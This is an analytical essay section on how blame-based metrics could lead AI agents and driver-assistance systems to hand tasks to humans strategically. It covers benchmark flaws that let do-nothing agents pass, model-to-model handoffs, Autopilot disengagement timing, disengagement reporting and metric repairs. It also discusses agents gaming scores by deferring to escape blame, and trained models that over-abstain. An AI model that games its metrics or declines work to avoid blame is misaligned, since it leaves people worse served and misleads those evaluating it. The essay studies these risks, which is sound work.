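DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju got cleaner results by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked calculations. The model learned to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the chance of error by the cost ratio and escalate if the result exceeded 1. It then chose correctly in every case except one exact tie, including on film ratings, which it had never seen in training. Without the hint, it made up an accuracy figure, and its score fell to about 84%.

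The model learned the in-control rule, pL > k, which ignores the human's accuracy, so it would hand a task back whenever pL exceeded k, even if the human were worse at the task. You et al. trained their models on a rule that includes the expert's accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore push a model towards either the harm rule or the in-control rule, depending on what the designer puts in the training target.

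Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-32B to ask about gaps in its tasks. Each question about a gap earned 0.3 points, and each irrelevant or repeated question lost 0.1. The model also earned a bonus at the end based on the share of gaps it found. On new tasks, the trained model asked about more of the gaps, wasted fewer questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa.

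However, the reward strongly favored asking questions. In a task with four gaps, finding one earns 0.3 plus 0.25 points, so asking raises the expected reward whenever a question has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new gap. A designer who wanted the agent to spare a busy colleague would need a larger penalty. The reward also didn't depend on whether the agent finished the task, so the agent solved more tasks because the benchmark ties success to asking.

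None of these experiments rewarded a model for escaping blame. Their results suggest that a model fine-tuned to follow the in-control rule would probably do so, even with people not encountered in training. Learning the same rule from reward alone is harder, and training can overshoot, as when the abstaining models stopped answering almost all questions.

A developer can also take the decision away from the model. You et al. let eight models either answer trivia questions or pass them to a larger model that was right about 64% of the time. They then kept the answers the same but replaced each model's choice with a formula that compared the expected scores for answering and passing. This raised scores by 0.18 to 0.27 points per question. In the formula, a single accuracy figure for each model worked as well as an estimate of its confidence on each question.

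### Good scores for doing nothing

Scores can favour handing over even if no model changes its behaviour in response to them, because developers use them to choose between agents. On τ-bench, the customer-service test described earlier, an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, because leaving the database unchanged counts as a pass when the right response is to refuse. An agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports that an agent that prints all the data it can find passes 40%, because some tasks also check for particular text in the replies.

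Transferring a customer to a human also leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that immediately transferred every customer should score about as well as one that does nothing, regardless of how the human handles the request.

On one public leaderboard, transferring a customer also ensured that the conversation was graded. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examined the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which ran τ-bench's airline tasks with several agents. τ-bench grades a conversation only if the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. HAL's general-purpose agent often finished its work, sent a closing message and exited before either happened. HAL recorded these ungraded conversations as failures. It graded only 51% of this agent's conversations, compared with 98% for an agent written for the benchmark.

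So this agent could earn credit for transferring a customer but often earned none for completing the job and saying goodbye. Liu graded the missing conversations under τ-bench's own rule, using the 41 tasks whose solution reads or changes the database. The general-purpose agent's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, closing its 13-point gap with the specialised agent. Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent can pass without changing the database, so it partly reflects the older flaw. But 23 of the missing conversations contained a database change that the task required, and HAL had recorded these solved tasks as failures.

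There is no sign that any agent transferred customers in order to be graded. The danger is that a developer could pick an agent from this leaderboard partly because it transfers customers more often.

Corrections have been partial. HAL's maintainers reproduced Liu's findings and added warnings to the leaderboard in October 2026, but left the archived scores unchanged. The leaderboard's page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks and links to a version without them. *𝜏³-Bench*, an update from the test's developer, Sierra, corrects tasks and tightens the grading, but the announcement gives no new score for an agent that does nothing. The second version, τ²-bench, still has many tasks where refusing is the right response, according to *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026). *Establishing Best Practices* recommends that benchmarks publish the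 scores of trivial agents. Customer service benchmarks should include an agent that transfers every customer.

### Taking over a half-finished task

A score that stops at the handoff also misses damage that the first agent leaves behind. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) measured this damage with pairs of language models fixing bugs in real software. A cheaper, weaker model began each task, and a stronger one took over partway through. No people were involved, so the results apply to human takeovers only by analogy.

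The Claude pair was Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and the GPT pair was GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol. These are averages over seven switching points:

| Who did the work | Claude pair: solved | Cost per task | GPT pair: solved | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker model alone | 60.7% | $0.40 | 58.7% | $0.06 |
| Stronger model alone | 79.2% | $0.72 | 83.7% | $0.47 |
| Stronger model takes over, sees the full history | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
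| Stronger model takes over, sees only the edited files | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |
| Stronger model starts again from scratch | 79.2% | $0.90 | 83.7% | $0.51 |

(The last row is a calculation. It combines the stronger model's own results with the cost of the abandoned work.)

The stronger Claude model failed on 20.8% of tasks when it worked alone and on 30.8% when it took over with the full history. For the GPT pair, the failure rate doubled from 16.3% to 32.5%. Handing over still led to fewer failures than letting the weaker model finish. But q was much higher than the receiver's usual failure rate, and an in-control metric would count the extra failures against the receiver. A designer who estimates q from how well people do when they handle a task from the start could also underestimate it.

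The stronger model did better when it saw only the edited files, so the history itself caused some of the harm. The model may have followed the weaker model's mistaken approach. The full-history version did not indicate that another model had done the earlier work, whereas a person who takes over usually knows this. The history helped when Haiku took over from Opus. Haiku solved 65.6% of tasks with the history and 60.9% without it.

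The loss depends on the kind of work. When the stronger GPT model took over a web-search task, it recovered 96% of the difference between the two models, presumably because the facts the weaker model had already found were still useful. In tasks where the user revealed the requirements gradually, the stronger Claude model recovered 86%, since the weaker one could not finish before the last requirement arrived.

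Ganz and colleagues fixed the switching points in advance, regardless of how the task was going. An agent that handed over a task only when it expected to fail would probably leave its successor with worse material to work from.

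## Driver-assistance systems that disengage before a crash

Road crashes provide evidence about real handoffs, in which a machine stops acting and a person has to take over. The finding that looks most like strategic deference comes from the sixteen Tesla crashes that NHTSA examined in 2022, in which Autopilot released control, on average, less than a second before impact. Futurism, a technology news site, said this cast doubt on crash reports that had supposedly cleared Autopilot.

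It's reasonable to distrust any crash report that covers only the moment of impact, but the finding doesn't show that Autopilot learned to disengage before crashes to make a statistic look better, or that Tesla designed it to.

### What the drivers could see

In all of the crashes, Teslas hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles on controlled-access highways. Where video was available, NHTSA found that the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the eleven crashes with more detailed data, all the drivers had their hands on the wheel, but none took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Nine of the eleven cars gave no attention warning until the final minute before impact, and four of those nine gave none at all during that stretch of Autopilot use. So most of these drivers seem to have satisfied the car's attention checks without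 watching the road.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers many more crashes. The agency reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was in use, and studied 446 of them in detail. In 143 of those 446, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. For 109 of the 143, there was enough data to work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard:

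| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes |
| --- | --- |
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In 59 of the 109 crashes (54%), an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to react. NHTSA could also determine how drivers responded in 135 crashes. In 82% of these, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all, and in 78% the driver steered that late or not at all.

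The percentages show that in these crashes, the driver was a poor backup long before Autopilot disengaged. NHTSA blamed this on a weak system for keeping drivers engaged, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled every model with Autopilot to strengthen that system. The percentages don't measure how often drivers fail to react in general, because a driver who brakes in time usually has no crash for NHTSA to study.

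### Why Autopilot might let go so late

Autopilot does not improve Tesla's published crash figures by disengaging in the last second before impact, because Tesla's five-second rule, which was already in its 2020 impact report, still counts those crashes. As in the timing model, a system that responded to this rule would disengage slightly more than five seconds before impact.

The way NHTSA chose the crashes also limits what can be inferred from the average. It opened the investigation because Teslas were hitting emergency vehicles with Autopilot engaged. A crash in which Autopilot had disengaged twenty seconds before impact would have been less likely to be included, so the average time between disengagement and impact would probably be short whatever the reason for disengaging.

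There are at least three more ordinary explanations. First, the driver may have switched Autopilot off by braking or steering at the last moment, in which case the system didn't hand off control. NHTSA notes that Autosteer, the steering half of Autopilot, turns off when a driver tries to steer manually. The figures on late reactions fit this explanation, but they combine drivers who braked in the last second with drivers who never braked, so they don't show how many Autopilot sessions ended this way.

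Automatic emergency braking, a separate safety feature that intervened in about half of the sixteen crashes, may also explain the timing. If Tesla's software cancels Autopilot when emergency braking begins, that would be enough to explain why Autopilot disengaged when it did in those crashes. NHTSA's summary doesn't give the order of events.

Or Autopilot may have detected the obstacle too late, determined that it couldn't handle the situation, and disengaged. This would be a real handoff, but a nearly useless one, since a driver can do little in a fraction of a second. But it could result from a simple engineering rule unrelated to scores.

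NHTSA was looking for a safety defect, so the fact that it didn't discuss motives doesn't rule out a policy that tracked a metric. But there is no positive evidence of strategic deference in this case, and the ordinary explanations account for the timing of the disengagements at least as well.

### Records that could settle the cause

Investigators would need a log of what ended each Autopilot session, with timestamps precise enough to show the order in which the driver braked or steered, emergency braking engaged and any internal fault occurred. Such records can be decisive. In July 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reported on a Tesla that hit a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode'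 Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2025) describes a December 2024 rule that increased the amount of pre-crash data ordinary crash recorders must capture from five seconds to twenty. NHTSA proposed further changes in November 2025 after petitions to reconsider the rule. Twenty seconds of data would show whether a driver had braked, but the reason the automation switched off may still be recorded only in the manufacturer's logs.

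Crash logs alone wouldn't be enough to detect strategic deference. Judging whether the system's handoffs were good on average would also require the cases in which it disengaged and the driver avoided a crash. Tesla's cars already monitor attention, so the company could compare how readily the system hands over to attentive and inattentive drivers in similar traffic. If there were no difference, the system would be ignoring q, although a crude abort rule would do that too. The test from the theory section, changing the five-second rule and seeing whether the handoffs change too, would provide stronger evidence.

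It can even be hard to tell who was in control. In 55 of the 446 crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, the driver seems to have switched off Autosteer by accident while cruise control stayed on. The car kept its speed, but nobody was steering, and it drifted out of its lane. In 43 of these cases, the crash came less than five seconds after the driver overrode Autosteer. A log that recorded only "Autopilot off" would make it look as if the driver had taken over, when he may not have known he had to.

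### What manufacturers have to report

NHTSA's Standing General Order uses the same thirty-second window for driver assistance (Level 2) and for automated driving (Levels 3 to 5), but the crashes that count are different:

| | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report within five days | a death, a person taken to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | the same, and any crash after which a vehicle was towed |
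| Report monthly | nothing further | other crashes with property damage, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the car was the only vehicle involved, or the car struck something |

NHTSA asks for more from automated driving because the system does all of the driving. A Level 2 system, by contrast, never takes legal responsibility away from the driver. Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety case for European approval of its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, describes Level 2 as a division of responsibility, not a measure of technical ability. A handoff from a Level 2 system therefore can't transfer much legal responsibility, but it can change the crash statistics and, as the experiments on blame suggest, perhaps whom people blame.

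The order dates from 2021, and its third amendment took effect on 16 June 2025. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* describes the changes, which include a property-damage threshold for minor crashes and fewer duplicate reports. For Level 2 systems, the most important change is that the criteria no longer include a tow-away, which NHTSA's pre-amendment *Summary Report* on driver assistance lists among the outcomes that made a crash reportable. A fall in reported Level 2 crashes after June 2025 could therefore come from the rule change rather than better driving.

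Some companies and organisations asked for further changes in 2026, when NHTSA sought a three-year renewal of its approval to collect the reports. NHTSA kept the order as it was in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), published in May. It said the thirty-second window was needed to allow for the time a handoff takes and for "mode confusion", in which a driver is unsure whether the car is driving. It also said that changing the window would make new reports hard to compare with old ones, and invited more research on the question.

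NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements* gave November 2025 as the planned date for a proposal, but in May 2026 the agency was still saying it planned to propose the rule.

### How many crashes a window catches

Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation*, gives figures for automated driving that show why a window matters. Espeland, who works at NHTSA, looked at reported crashes in which an automated system had been engaged at some point in the thirty seconds beforehand. These are the figures for light vehicles from July 2021 to June 2025:

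| Year | Crashes | No safety driver | Safety driver, system engaged at impact | Safety driver, system disengaged intentionally | Safety driver, system not engaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 65 | 5% | 57% | 28% | 11% |
| 2022 | 148 | 14% | 66% | 13% | 8% |
| 2023 | 295 | 70% | 20% | 6% | 3% |
| 2024 | 495 | 84% | 10% | 4% | 2% |
| 2025 | 434 | 89% | 6% | 3% | 1% |

Based on the rounded percentages, about 400 of these crashes involved a car with a safety driver, and the system was off at impact in roughly a third of them. An in-control metric with no window before impact would have left out that third.

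But most of the omitted crashes were probably not handoffs. "Disengaged intentionally" suggests that a test driver chose to take over, often with good reason. In one case, a car was reversing towards the test vehicle, so the operator took control and reversed away, but the other car kept coming and hit it. Counting that crash against the automated system would be harsh, which is a drawback of any time window that counts crashes after disengagement.

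The table also shows that by 2025 nearly nine in ten of these crashes involved a car with no safety driver, so nobody was in the driver's seat to take over.

### Tesla's five seconds

Tesla also uses a five-second window in its newer figures for Full Self-Driving. The news story *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* quotes Tesla's explanation that this includes crashes where a driver disengages the system or "where the system aborts on its own shortly before impact". Tesla thus acknowledges that such aborts can happen. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman approves of Tesla counting crashes regardless of blame, but he argues that the report has many weaknesses, including an overstated comparison figure.

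The severity threshold probably matters more than the window. In its 2020 report, Tesla counted only crashes in which an airbag or another active restraint deployed. It reported 0.2 of these per million miles with Autopilot engaged, compared with a US average of 2.0 crashes. But NHTSA found that only 18% of police-reported crashes in 2021 involved an airbag deployment. If the US average covers all police-reported crashes, as Tesla's discussion implies, the comparable figure is about 0.36, and Autopilot's advantage falls from a factor of ten to about two. Even that would overstate the advantage if people use Autopilot mainly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile.

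Tesla doesn't hear about every crash. A car can report one only if it has a mobile connection and its antenna survives, and NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's system had missed. Counting crashes up to thirty seconds after Autopilot disengages, instead of five, would still miss those that go unreported.

### California's opposite incentive

For more than a decade, California published a statistic with the opposite flaw. From 2014, its rules required companies testing automated cars to report each time a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. These events, called disengagements, include both handoffs and takeovers that the driver started. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) notes that the reports were never meant for comparing companies. Journalists and investors compared companies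 anyway, usually by dividing miles driven by disengagements.

An in-control metric rewards a system for giving up control too readily, whereas miles per disengagement rewards it for keeping control too long. This is because a justified handoff lowers the figure as much as a needless one, and a mistake doesn't lower it at all if the driver doesn't take over.

This affected behaviour at Starsky Robotics, which developed self-driving trucks. According to the company's account in HackerNoon's *Why miles per disengagement misses the point*, managers told staff that investors cared about the figure, and it improved for a few weeks. Then the chief technology officer rode in the truck. It still had problems, but the safety driver had stopped taking over unless other traffic was in danger, thinking this would help the company.

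A human, not the driving software, was responding to the metric, so this isn't evidence about trained agents. But it is a first-hand account of both the motive and the behaviour, which almost none of the hospital studies include. It also shows that a metric can change behaviour with little pressure, because nobody had told the driver to take fewer precautions. A company can get the same improvement in the metric by choosing easy roads for testing. Starsky noted that it could have truthfully claimed very long runs without a disengagement by engaging its system only where the system performed best.

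*California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*, a post on a self-driving car blog, argues that companies should tell safety drivers to disengage if anything seems at all scary, and that no metric should penalise them for it. California has now moved in that direction. In February 2026 it released reports covering more than 9 million test miles, and on 28 April it adopted rules that replace disengagement reporting, with some provisions taking effect immediately and others later (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

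Under the new rules, a test driver's takeover counts only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the old reports included precautionary and routine interventions and gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies must also report miles driven, driverless cars that get stuck, and hard braking. A braking event counts if the car decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more.

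The change removes most of the penalty for caution. But someone now has to decide whether a takeover was a response to a system failure or a precaution, and the company has an interest in the answer. Hard braking is more difficult to reclassify because it depends on measurements, not on why someone took over.

### How long people need to take over

All of these windows depend on assumptions about how quickly a person can take control. Researchers usually measure takeover time from the moment a car asks for help until the driver first responds, for example by braking or steering. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a 2019 meta-analysis by Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues, combined 129 studies. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and when the request included a sound or vibration, not just a visual signal. They responded more slowly when they were holding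 a phone or tablet, or doing something else that kept their eyes off the road.

When nothing is urgent, people can take much longer. In a 2017 simulator experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. A five-second window would cover the quickest of these drivers but not the slowest. NHTSA's thirty-second window would cover them all, which is some support for the longer window.

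A short warning can be unsafe even when it makes drivers respond faster. In a 2013 simulator study, Christian Gold and colleagues gave distracted drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with five seconds decided sooner what to do, but generally drove worse. Takeover time measures only when a driver starts to act, so a driver who brakes without checking the mirrors can still have a short one. These studies support the general shape of the timing model, in which q rises as warning time falls, but they don't establish the failure probabilities it assumed.

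Evidence from real roads is limited. California's early disengagement reports had to include how long each driver took to assume control, and *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019) analyses the times reported from 2015 to 2017. But these were test drivers whose job was to expect failures, so an ordinary owner on a long motorway trip would probably be slower.

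### Laws that make the car wait

Some newer laws limit how a system may give up control. UN Regulation 157, which many countries apply to Level 3 lane-keeping systems, requires the system to keep driving after it issues a "transition demand" for the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a minimum-risk manoeuvre, typically slowing to a stop, but normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand. For an event the system can foresee, such as the end of a motorway, it must issue the demand early enough that the car could still stop before reaching it. If a collision is imminent, the system must act to avoid it or reduce its severity, so sounding an alert and disengaging one second before a crash would violate the regulation.

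The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available and to record why control passed between them, including whether the driver braked, steered or used a switch. Much the same records would settle what happened in the Autopilot crashes.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies a similar idea to criminal responsibility. While an authorised car drives itself, the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for how it drives. After a transition demand, this immunity lasts until the person takes control or the transition period runs out. The car must also be able to deal safely with someone who never responds.

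| | When does the human become responsible for the driving? | What if the human doesn't respond? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level 2 driver assistance | responsible throughout | depends on the system (Tesla's warns an inattentive driver, then slows to a stop) |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | on taking control, or when the transition period ends | the car must deal with the situation safely |

An attribution window still allows a late handoff but counts the crash against the system. A transition period delays the handoff itself, so it protects the driver and other road users as well as keeping the statistics accurate. It works only if the system detects hazards early enough, or can handle those it detects late without the driver. That is demanding for a system like Autopilot, which in NHTSA's sixteen crashes didn't avoid vehicles that a driver could have seen for eight seconds before impact.

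Neither law requires a system to compare its driving with the driver's. A car scored only on crashes that happen while it is in control could give ten seconds' notice every time and still hand over whenever its risk of crashing rose, even to a driver who was awake and available but worse than the car at driving in fog.

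## Changing the metric: what each repair fixes and what it breaks

To stop a car from handing over to a worse driver, designers have to make the car's score depend on q, the human's chance of failure. They can do this in several ways.

The three drivers from the theory section make a convenient test. As before, L is 100, k is 2 and p is 0.10, and only the handoff to the alert driver (q = 0.01) is warranted, not those to the driver in fog (0.10) or the dozing driver (0.30). Keeping control costs the car 10 points on average in all three cases, so it hands over whenever the expected charge for doing so is below 10:

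| What the car pays for a handoff | Alert driver | Driver in fog | Dozing driver | Who gets the wheel | Total expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fee of 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | all three | 47 |
| Fee of 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | nobody | 30 |
| Fee of 2, plus half of later failures | 2.5 | 7 | 17 | alert driver, driver in fog | 25 |
| Fee of 2, plus all later failures | 3 | 12 | 32 | alert driver | 23 |

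### Flat fees and systems that never let go

No flat fee gets all three cases right, because p is the same in each. Any fee below 10 allows every handoff, and any fee above 10 prevents them all, including the one that would have cut the expected harm from 10 to 3.

A designer could instead set the penalty at 3, 12 or 32 depending on the driver. That would reproduce the last row of the table without waiting to see who crashes, but it would require an estimate of q for each driver.

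A high fee has the opposite flaw from an in-control metric, because it makes the system keep control when it should hand over. The containment rate, a common customer service metric, has the same flaw. It measures the share of conversations that an automated agent finishes without transferring the customer to a person. Suppose 1,000 customers contact a chatbot, which solves the problems of 600 and transfers the other 400, for a containment rate of 60%. The company then makes the transfer option harder to find, and 200 of the 400 give up. Containment rises to 80%, although the chatbot solves no more problems and 200 fewer people reach someone who might help.

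This follows from how the rate is defined and doesn't show how often companies or their chatbots exploit it. But the safety driver at Starsky Robotics who tried to improve a disengagement figure by no longer taking over was responding to a similar incentive.

The obvious correction is to count the problems that remain unsolved a week later, whoever was supposed to solve them, and to add a charge for each transfer equal to the cost of the employee's time. The chatbot would then gain nothing when a customer gives up. This applies the last row of the table to a call centre.

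### Charging for a share of later failures

In the theory section, complaints and lawsuits brought a fraction f of later failures back to the system's score. A designer can instead set that fraction directly. If it is s, the system does best by handing over when

pL > k + sqL

At s = 0.5, the car stops handing over to the dozing driver but still hands over in fog. In general, it makes unwarranted handoffs when p is between k/L + sq and k/L + q. For the driver in fog, that range is 7% to 12%.

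Half a share cuts total expected harm from 47 to 25, close to the lowest possible figure of 23. In the handoffs that remain, the human is only slightly worse than the system, or not enough better to justify the interruption.

At s = 1 the car follows the harm rule, provided that k equals the true value of the human's time. If the designer sets k to zero, the car will interrupt a driver who is only one percentage point safer than it is, using 2 units of time to prevent 1 unit of harm. If the designer sets k to 10, the car will keep control even when the alert driver is available, because it would lose 11 points by handing over.

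Full attribution also makes the score noisier, because the car now loses points when the driver has bad luck. Suppose an agent learns by trying both options and comparing their average scores, and the difference must be twice its standard error to count. To learn that it should hand over to the alert driver, it needs about 80 trials of each option. To learn that it shouldn't hand over in fog, it needs about 1,800 of each, because the difference is only 2 points and each crash subtracts 100. Running that many trials is easy in a simulator but would be unacceptable on a road.

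More data averages out noise but not differences between customers. If two companies sell identical driving systems, one to professional chauffeurs and the other to teenagers, the company selling to teenagers will have a worse record. Evaluators could adjust for this, as New York adjusted surgeons' death rates for how ill their patients were, but people would probably argue about whether the adjustment was good enough, as they did in New York.

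The people who take over may also respond to the change. Suppose the alert driver fails 1% of the time when she concentrates, which takes 0.5 units of effort, and would fail 3% of the time if she didn't. Concentrating prevents 2 units of expected harm. If she is held responsible for only the remaining share, 1 − s, concentrating is worth the effort when (1 − s) × 2 is more than 0.5, so s must be below 0.75. But the car stops handing over in fog only when s is above 0.8, so no split of the blame that adds up to 100% both keeps her concentrating and stops those handovers.

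Scores don't have to add up to 100%, however. A designer can count the same crash fully against both the car and the driver. This problem may be small in a car anyway, since the driver could be hurt in a crash. It would be larger for, say, an employee who approves loans referred by an AI system and learns that every mistake will go on the system's record.

### Windows, and whoever took the case first

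An attribution window counts a crash fully against the system, but only if the crash happens within a set time after the handoff. If nine in ten of the crashes that follow a handoff happen within thirty seconds, a thirty-second window works like s = 0.9 and stops both bad handoffs. If only half of them do, it works like s = 0.5. But the system can lower this fraction by handing over earlier.

A window that never expires takes away that option. Clinical trials have a similar principle, called intention to treat. Researchers count every patient in the group they were assigned to, whatever treatment they ended up having. Suppose a trial assigns 100 patients to surgery and 100 to drugs, and the surgery does nothing. Ten people in each group die in the first month, before any operations take place, and ten more in each group die later. If the researchers count only the patients who had surgery,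 the surgery group's death rate is 10 out of 90, or 11%, compared with 20% in the drug group. Under intention to treat, the rate is 20% in both groups.

Under the equivalent rule for an AI system, a case the system has accepted stays on its record until the case is over, no matter who finishes it. (Thirty-day mortality works similarly when it assigns a patient to the hospital that first admitted him.) In the three cases, this has the same effect as s = 1.

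If a system chooses which cases to accept, this repair doesn't stop it from keeping the dangerous ones off its record. A trial prevents this kind of selection by assigning patients at random, so that no surgeon can decline the sickest ones. For an AI system, either somebody else has to assign the cases or the score has to include the ones it refused.

A trip-long rule also counts failures unrelated to the handoff. If a driver takes over at a motorway exit and scrapes a pillar in a car park an hour later, the rule counts the scrape against the car.

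### Pupils who leave before the census

English secondary schools are a useful analogy because they have experienced both the problem and several proposed repairs. The analogy is imperfect, since pupils differ from driving tasks and schools have many reasons to part with a pupil. School performance tables count the results of pupils who are on a school's roll in January of Year 11, the year they take their GCSEs, so a pupil who leaves in December doesn't count. FFT Education Datalab, a research group that analyses school data, points out that this gives schools an incentive to exclude pupils who may do badly or encourage them to leave.

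Of the 609,000 pupils who were in Year 7 (the first year of secondary school) in January 2020, 85% finished at the same school. Another 44,000 moved to a different mainstream school, and 46,000 left the mainstream state sector, including 24,000 for whom FFT Education Datalab could find no destination. Disadvantaged pupils were twice as likely as others to change schools or leave the sector. But families also emigrate, move house or choose a technical college that admits pupils at 14, so these figures don't show how many pupils schools pushed out.

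The timing of some departures is more suspicious. Tes' *Are schools temporarily off-rolling pupils in league-table loophole?* describes an analysis that found more than 500 cases over two years in which a Year 11 pupil was off the roll for the spring census and back at the school by summer. Just 16 schools accounted for 150 of the cases. One would look for the same kind of cluster around a counting rule in a car's handoffs. The cases are a tiny share of the more than half a million pupils who finish Year 11 every year.

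One proposed repair resembles intention to treat. FFT Education Datalab's *Three options for reflecting pupil movements in Key Stage 4 performance measures* (2025) recalculated each school's Progress 8 score, the main measure of how much pupils improve, using everyone who started there in Year 7. Of 3,134 schools, more than 2,100 saw their scores change by at most 0.1 grades per subject, while ten fell by at least half a grade and 22 rose by at least that much. The calculation has to assign some result to pupils who disappeared from the data. It assumed they achieved nothing, which unfairly lowers the score of a school whose pupils emigrated.

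Another option weights each pupil by time spent at the school, so a pupil who was there for 7 of the 14 terms counts as half. This changed fewer scores, with 77% of schools moving by 0.1 or less and only six falling by half a grade or more. An earlier version affected some schools more, lowering GCSE pass rates by up to 17 percentage points, and by 5 or more at 125 schools, according to Tes' *Ministers urged to tackle league table gaming*.

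In the car, time-weighting would set s to the fraction of the trip that the system drove. A handoff near the end of a trip would then count almost fully against the system. But the car would be free to hand over to the driver in fog during the first 80% of the trip, and to the dozing driver during roughly the first quarter. FFT Education Datalab similarly warns that some schools might still try to lose pupils early to reduce those pupils' weight.

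A rule that keeps counting a pupil's results after he moves must also account for its effect on the school that takes him in. FFT Education Datalab's *Who's left* (2017) explains that a school accepting a pupil whom another school had permanently excluded in the past two years could leave his results out of its own. That removes a reason to turn him away, but his results may then count for no school, because the excluding school's results include his only if it asks for this and he joins no other school. An AI metric could similarly leave the outcome of a handed-over case out of the record of the person who takes it on, as long as it still counts that outcome in the system's score.

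None of these options has been a priority for the government. The Department for Education's *Key stage 4 performance measures and targeted RISE extension* (2026), a consultation that opened in February, covered which subjects count, how to band schools and which schools need extra support. Its stated scope didn't include changing which school is accountable for a pupil who moves. Tes' *How schools will be measured under DfE reforms* (2026) reported that the government announced a major overhaul of school accountability on 30 November.

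### Scoring the joint result

Machine-learning researchers have mostly avoided the question of whose record a failure belongs on, by giving the system a single score for whatever the pair of them achieves. Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes*, did this for antibiotics. Their algorithm could choose one of four drugs for a urinary tract infection or defer to the doctor. The reward for deferring was

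r(defer) = r(a) + λ

where a is the drug the doctor chose, r(a) is the reward the algorithm would have got for choosing it, and λ is a small bonus. So if the doctor picked a drug that didn't work, the algorithm lost as much as if it had picked that drug itself.

The bonus works like a negative k. It rewards the algorithm for leaving doctors alone, because Boominathan and colleagues worried that doctors would start ignoring a system that interrupted them all the time. They scored an effective drug at 0.92 and avoiding a second-line drug (a broad-spectrum one that doctors try to save) at 0.08, and tried bonuses of up to 0.10. The bonus has to stay small, because at 0.10 the algorithm should defer even to a doctor who is about to use a second-line drug unnecessarily. Stepping in would gain only 0.08, less than the bonus for deferring.

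They trained the algorithm on hospital records from 2007 to 2013 and tested it on 3,941 samples from 2014 to 2016. Raising the bonus made it defer more. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the others, using the fact that deferring leaves the doctor's choice as it was:

| Cases left to doctors | Fewer ineffective prescriptions, where the algorithm decided | Less second-line use, where the algorithm decided | Fewer ineffective prescriptions, all cases | Less second-line use, all cases |
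| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45% | 2.0 points | 20 points | 1.1 points | 11 points |
| 85% | 3.1 points | 29 points | 0.5 points | 4 points |

When the algorithm could act on only a few cases, it picked ones where doctors did especially badly, which an agent that ignores q could not do. But the total benefit still shrank by more than half. A bonus for deferring causes this loss, and whether the bonus is worth it depends on how much interruptions bother doctors, which can't be determined from the records.

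In the antibiotic data, the laboratory had tested each infection against all four drugs, so Boominathan and colleagues knew what would have happened under the algorithm's choice as well as the doctor's. This is an unusual advantage. After a car crash, for example, nobody can test what would have happened under a different decision. The doctors in the records were also deciding every case themselves, without an algorithm, and might have chosen differently if one had referred only some of their patients to them.

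A driving system must repeatedly decide who should have control. *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues, 2020) adds up three terms at every step: the harm done on the road, whoever is driving; a penalty for using whichever driver has control; and a penalty for switching. The first term puts q into the score, and the other two split k into the burden of driving and the burden of being interrupted.

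They tested this on a simple simulated three-lane road, where the penalty was 2 for hitting grass, 4 for a stone and 10 for another car. The machine had learned to drive on empty roads, while the simulated human coped better with traffic. Over 20,000 short trips, the algorithm learned to leave light traffic to the machine and give heavy traffic to the human.

The system had no advance measure of how well the human drove, so it had to hand over control to get one. The method deliberately uses the most optimistic estimate of each driver that the evidence so far allows. That guarantees it will eventually identify the better driver, but it also gives bad drivers the wheel until there is enough evidence that they are bad. A system that is pessimistic about people never hands over, so it never gets the evidence that would correct an estimate that is too low.

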